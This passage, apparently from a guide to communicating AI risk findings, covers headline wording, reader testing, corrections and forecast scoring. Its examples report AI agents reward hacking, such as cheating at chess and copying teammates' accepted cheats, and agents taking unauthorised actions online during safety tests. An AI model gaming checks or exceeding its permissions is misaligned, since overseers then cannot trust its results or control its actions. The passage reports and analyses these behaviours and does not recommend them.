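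Any such rate also depends on how well the researchers detect cheating. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR searched the same runs in two ways, by having an AI monitor read them and by inspecting unusually high scores. The searches found five cases in total, but only two showed up in both, so METR thought it might have missed many more. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to avoid the problem by planting ways to cheat that a computer can reliably detect. NIST, the US standards institute, asks readers to treat its figures as what its tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model. "Researchers caught the model cheating in 5% of runs" is often more accurate than "the model cheats 5% of the time".

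### Reading the headline alone

Many people will see only the headline, in a search result or a friend's post. Cawley (2026) reported Gray Swan's results under the quotation *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, with the summary line "The end of reward hacking?" beneath it. Someone who saw only the headline would come away worried, while someone who saw only the summary might think researchers had nearly solved the problem.

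The headline of Whitehead (2026), *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, adds that open models, which anyone can download, fared worst. That was true in Gray Swan's test of whether attackers can take over an agent with hidden instructions, but the two worst models in the cheating test were both closed. Naming the test in the headline would have prevented the confusion.

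A headline can also be accurate but give readers almost no information. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) covered the AI Security Institute's tests of five models. A model that cheats in only 1% of runs has a 99% chance of cheating at least once in 500 runs, so "every model cheated" could be true whether the models cheat rarely or constantly. Including a cheating rate in the headline would have let readers tell the difference.

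Editors should check every version of a headline, because websites often show one to search engines and another to readers. The search title of Stokel-Walker's article, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, mentions the tests. The headline on the page describes the agents going "rogue" with "a heap of deception" but doesn't mention the tests. The omission matters less than it would for a simulation, since the agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet.

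Counts need the same care. The title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* appears above a count of 3,607 incidents on the Reward Hacking in the Wild site. The incidents are unverified user reports, as the site openly states. An automated classifier rated 40.7% of them as doing no real damage and 3.4% as severe. Nobody knows how many millions of uses they came from, so readers can't calculate a rate.

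### Testing a draft on readers

Asking readers how they understand a message is more reliable than having a reviewer predict how they will misunderstand it. The easiest test is to show the draft to ten people outside the field and have each explain it in their own words. If 30% of the audience would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one of the ten misreads it is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

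Comparing two drafts takes a proper experiment. The researcher assigns people to a version at random, and writes down the correct answers before anyone reads anything. For the Gray Swan message, the questions could be:

- Likelihood: do these results show how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in ordinary work? (No.)
- Cause: what were the agents doing when they cheated? (Taking improper shortcuts to finish a task.)
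- Action: what could a company that uses agents do about it? (Limit their permissions and check the records.)

Another group that reads something unrelated will show what people already believed. The researcher can also ask how worried people feel, but should report that separately. If readers of the second draft are more worried than readers of the third, and fewer of them answer the first question correctly, the second draft has worried them by misinforming them.

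Small experiments can easily miss a real improvement. Suppose half the readers of one version understand the likelihood correctly, and the writer hopes a new version will raise this to 60%. The number of people needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Two versions therefore need about 770 people in total. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 1,560 people per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

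Few campaign groups or newsrooms will do this for every article, but it makes sense for a message that will run for months or a headline format that an outlet uses every week.

### Corrections and updates

Once people start quoting a message, its author should look for misquotations, especially in the first day or two. A useful correction request gives the outlet the incorrect sentence, the original wording and a replacement short enough to paste in. For instance, when Briefly attributed Evan Hubinger's estimate to a former Anthropic employee, the replacement could have been, "Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts the risk at more than 10% within the next decade." If several outlets make the same mistake, the original was probably unclear, and the author should clarify it too.

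Corrections work better when they give people something to believe in place of the error. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports that at first attributed a warehouse fire to flammable materials in a closet. They later read that the closet had been empty, but many still used the materials to explain the fire. They did so less when they also read about evidence of arson. "AI doesn't cheat on 63% of jobs" is therefore a weaker correction than "63% was the rate for the worst of 20 models, in one company's tests".

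A message can also become wrong because the evidence changes. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, cites an experiment in which the non-profit Palisade Research told AI models to beat a much stronger chess program. Ward notes that the third version of Palisade's paper, from August 2025, replaced the figures that had circulated in the press. In that version, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 88% of its runs. Journalists who had reported the earlier figures correctly now had outdated articles online.

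Writers can prepare for changes in the evidence by dating their figures and naming the version of the source. When a claim changes, they should add a dated note at the top that gives the old claim, the new one and the reason, because silently replacing the text leaves earlier readers misinformed. Gray Swan tests each new release and publishes a log of its changes, so the third draft needs the words "as of December 2026" and someone responsible for checking the log.

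### Scoring forecasts

Speakers who make predictions should check later whether they were right. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a writer gives a 70% chance that Gray Swan will publish a cheating rate below 5% for a Google model by 30 June 2027. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if that happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

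The score on a single forecast means little, because well-calibrated 70% forecasts should still fail about three times in ten. A speaker should publish their average score across all their forecasts, including those that scored badly.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. Suppose a campaigner gives a 60% chance of a serious incident unless companies restrict their agents. If the companies do restrict them, the forecast is void. The campaigner has to define the restriction beforehand so that this can't become an excuse for a failed forecast. Nobody can give Amodei a Brier score for his forecast about swarms of agents, because he didn't attach a probability to it.

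### What a checklist can't catch

The review checks one message at a time. An outlet could publish 50 accurate articles about AI disasters and none about failed predictions of disaster, and every article might pass. Someone should occasionally read a few months of output together and ask what a regular reader would come to believe from it.

Reviewers also tend to miss mistakes they share with the writer. A colleague who shared the British ministers' beliefs about BSE would have approved their assurances about beef. An honest message can pass every question in the table and still mislead people if the writer has misunderstood the risk.

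The third draft may have this fault, even though every sentence in it is true. It treats cheating as a fixed trait of each model, so that a careful company could simply buy the model with the lowest rate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that agents copy one another. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. For a company that runs its agents in teams, a model's rate might matter less than whether one agent's cheat is accepted where the others can see it.

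A table of assumptions will leave out the ones nobody has thought to question. The best way to find them is to show the draft to someone who disagrees with the writer about AI risk and ask which assumption, if false, would most change the conclusion. If the writer can't rule that out, the message should mention that the assumption might be false.
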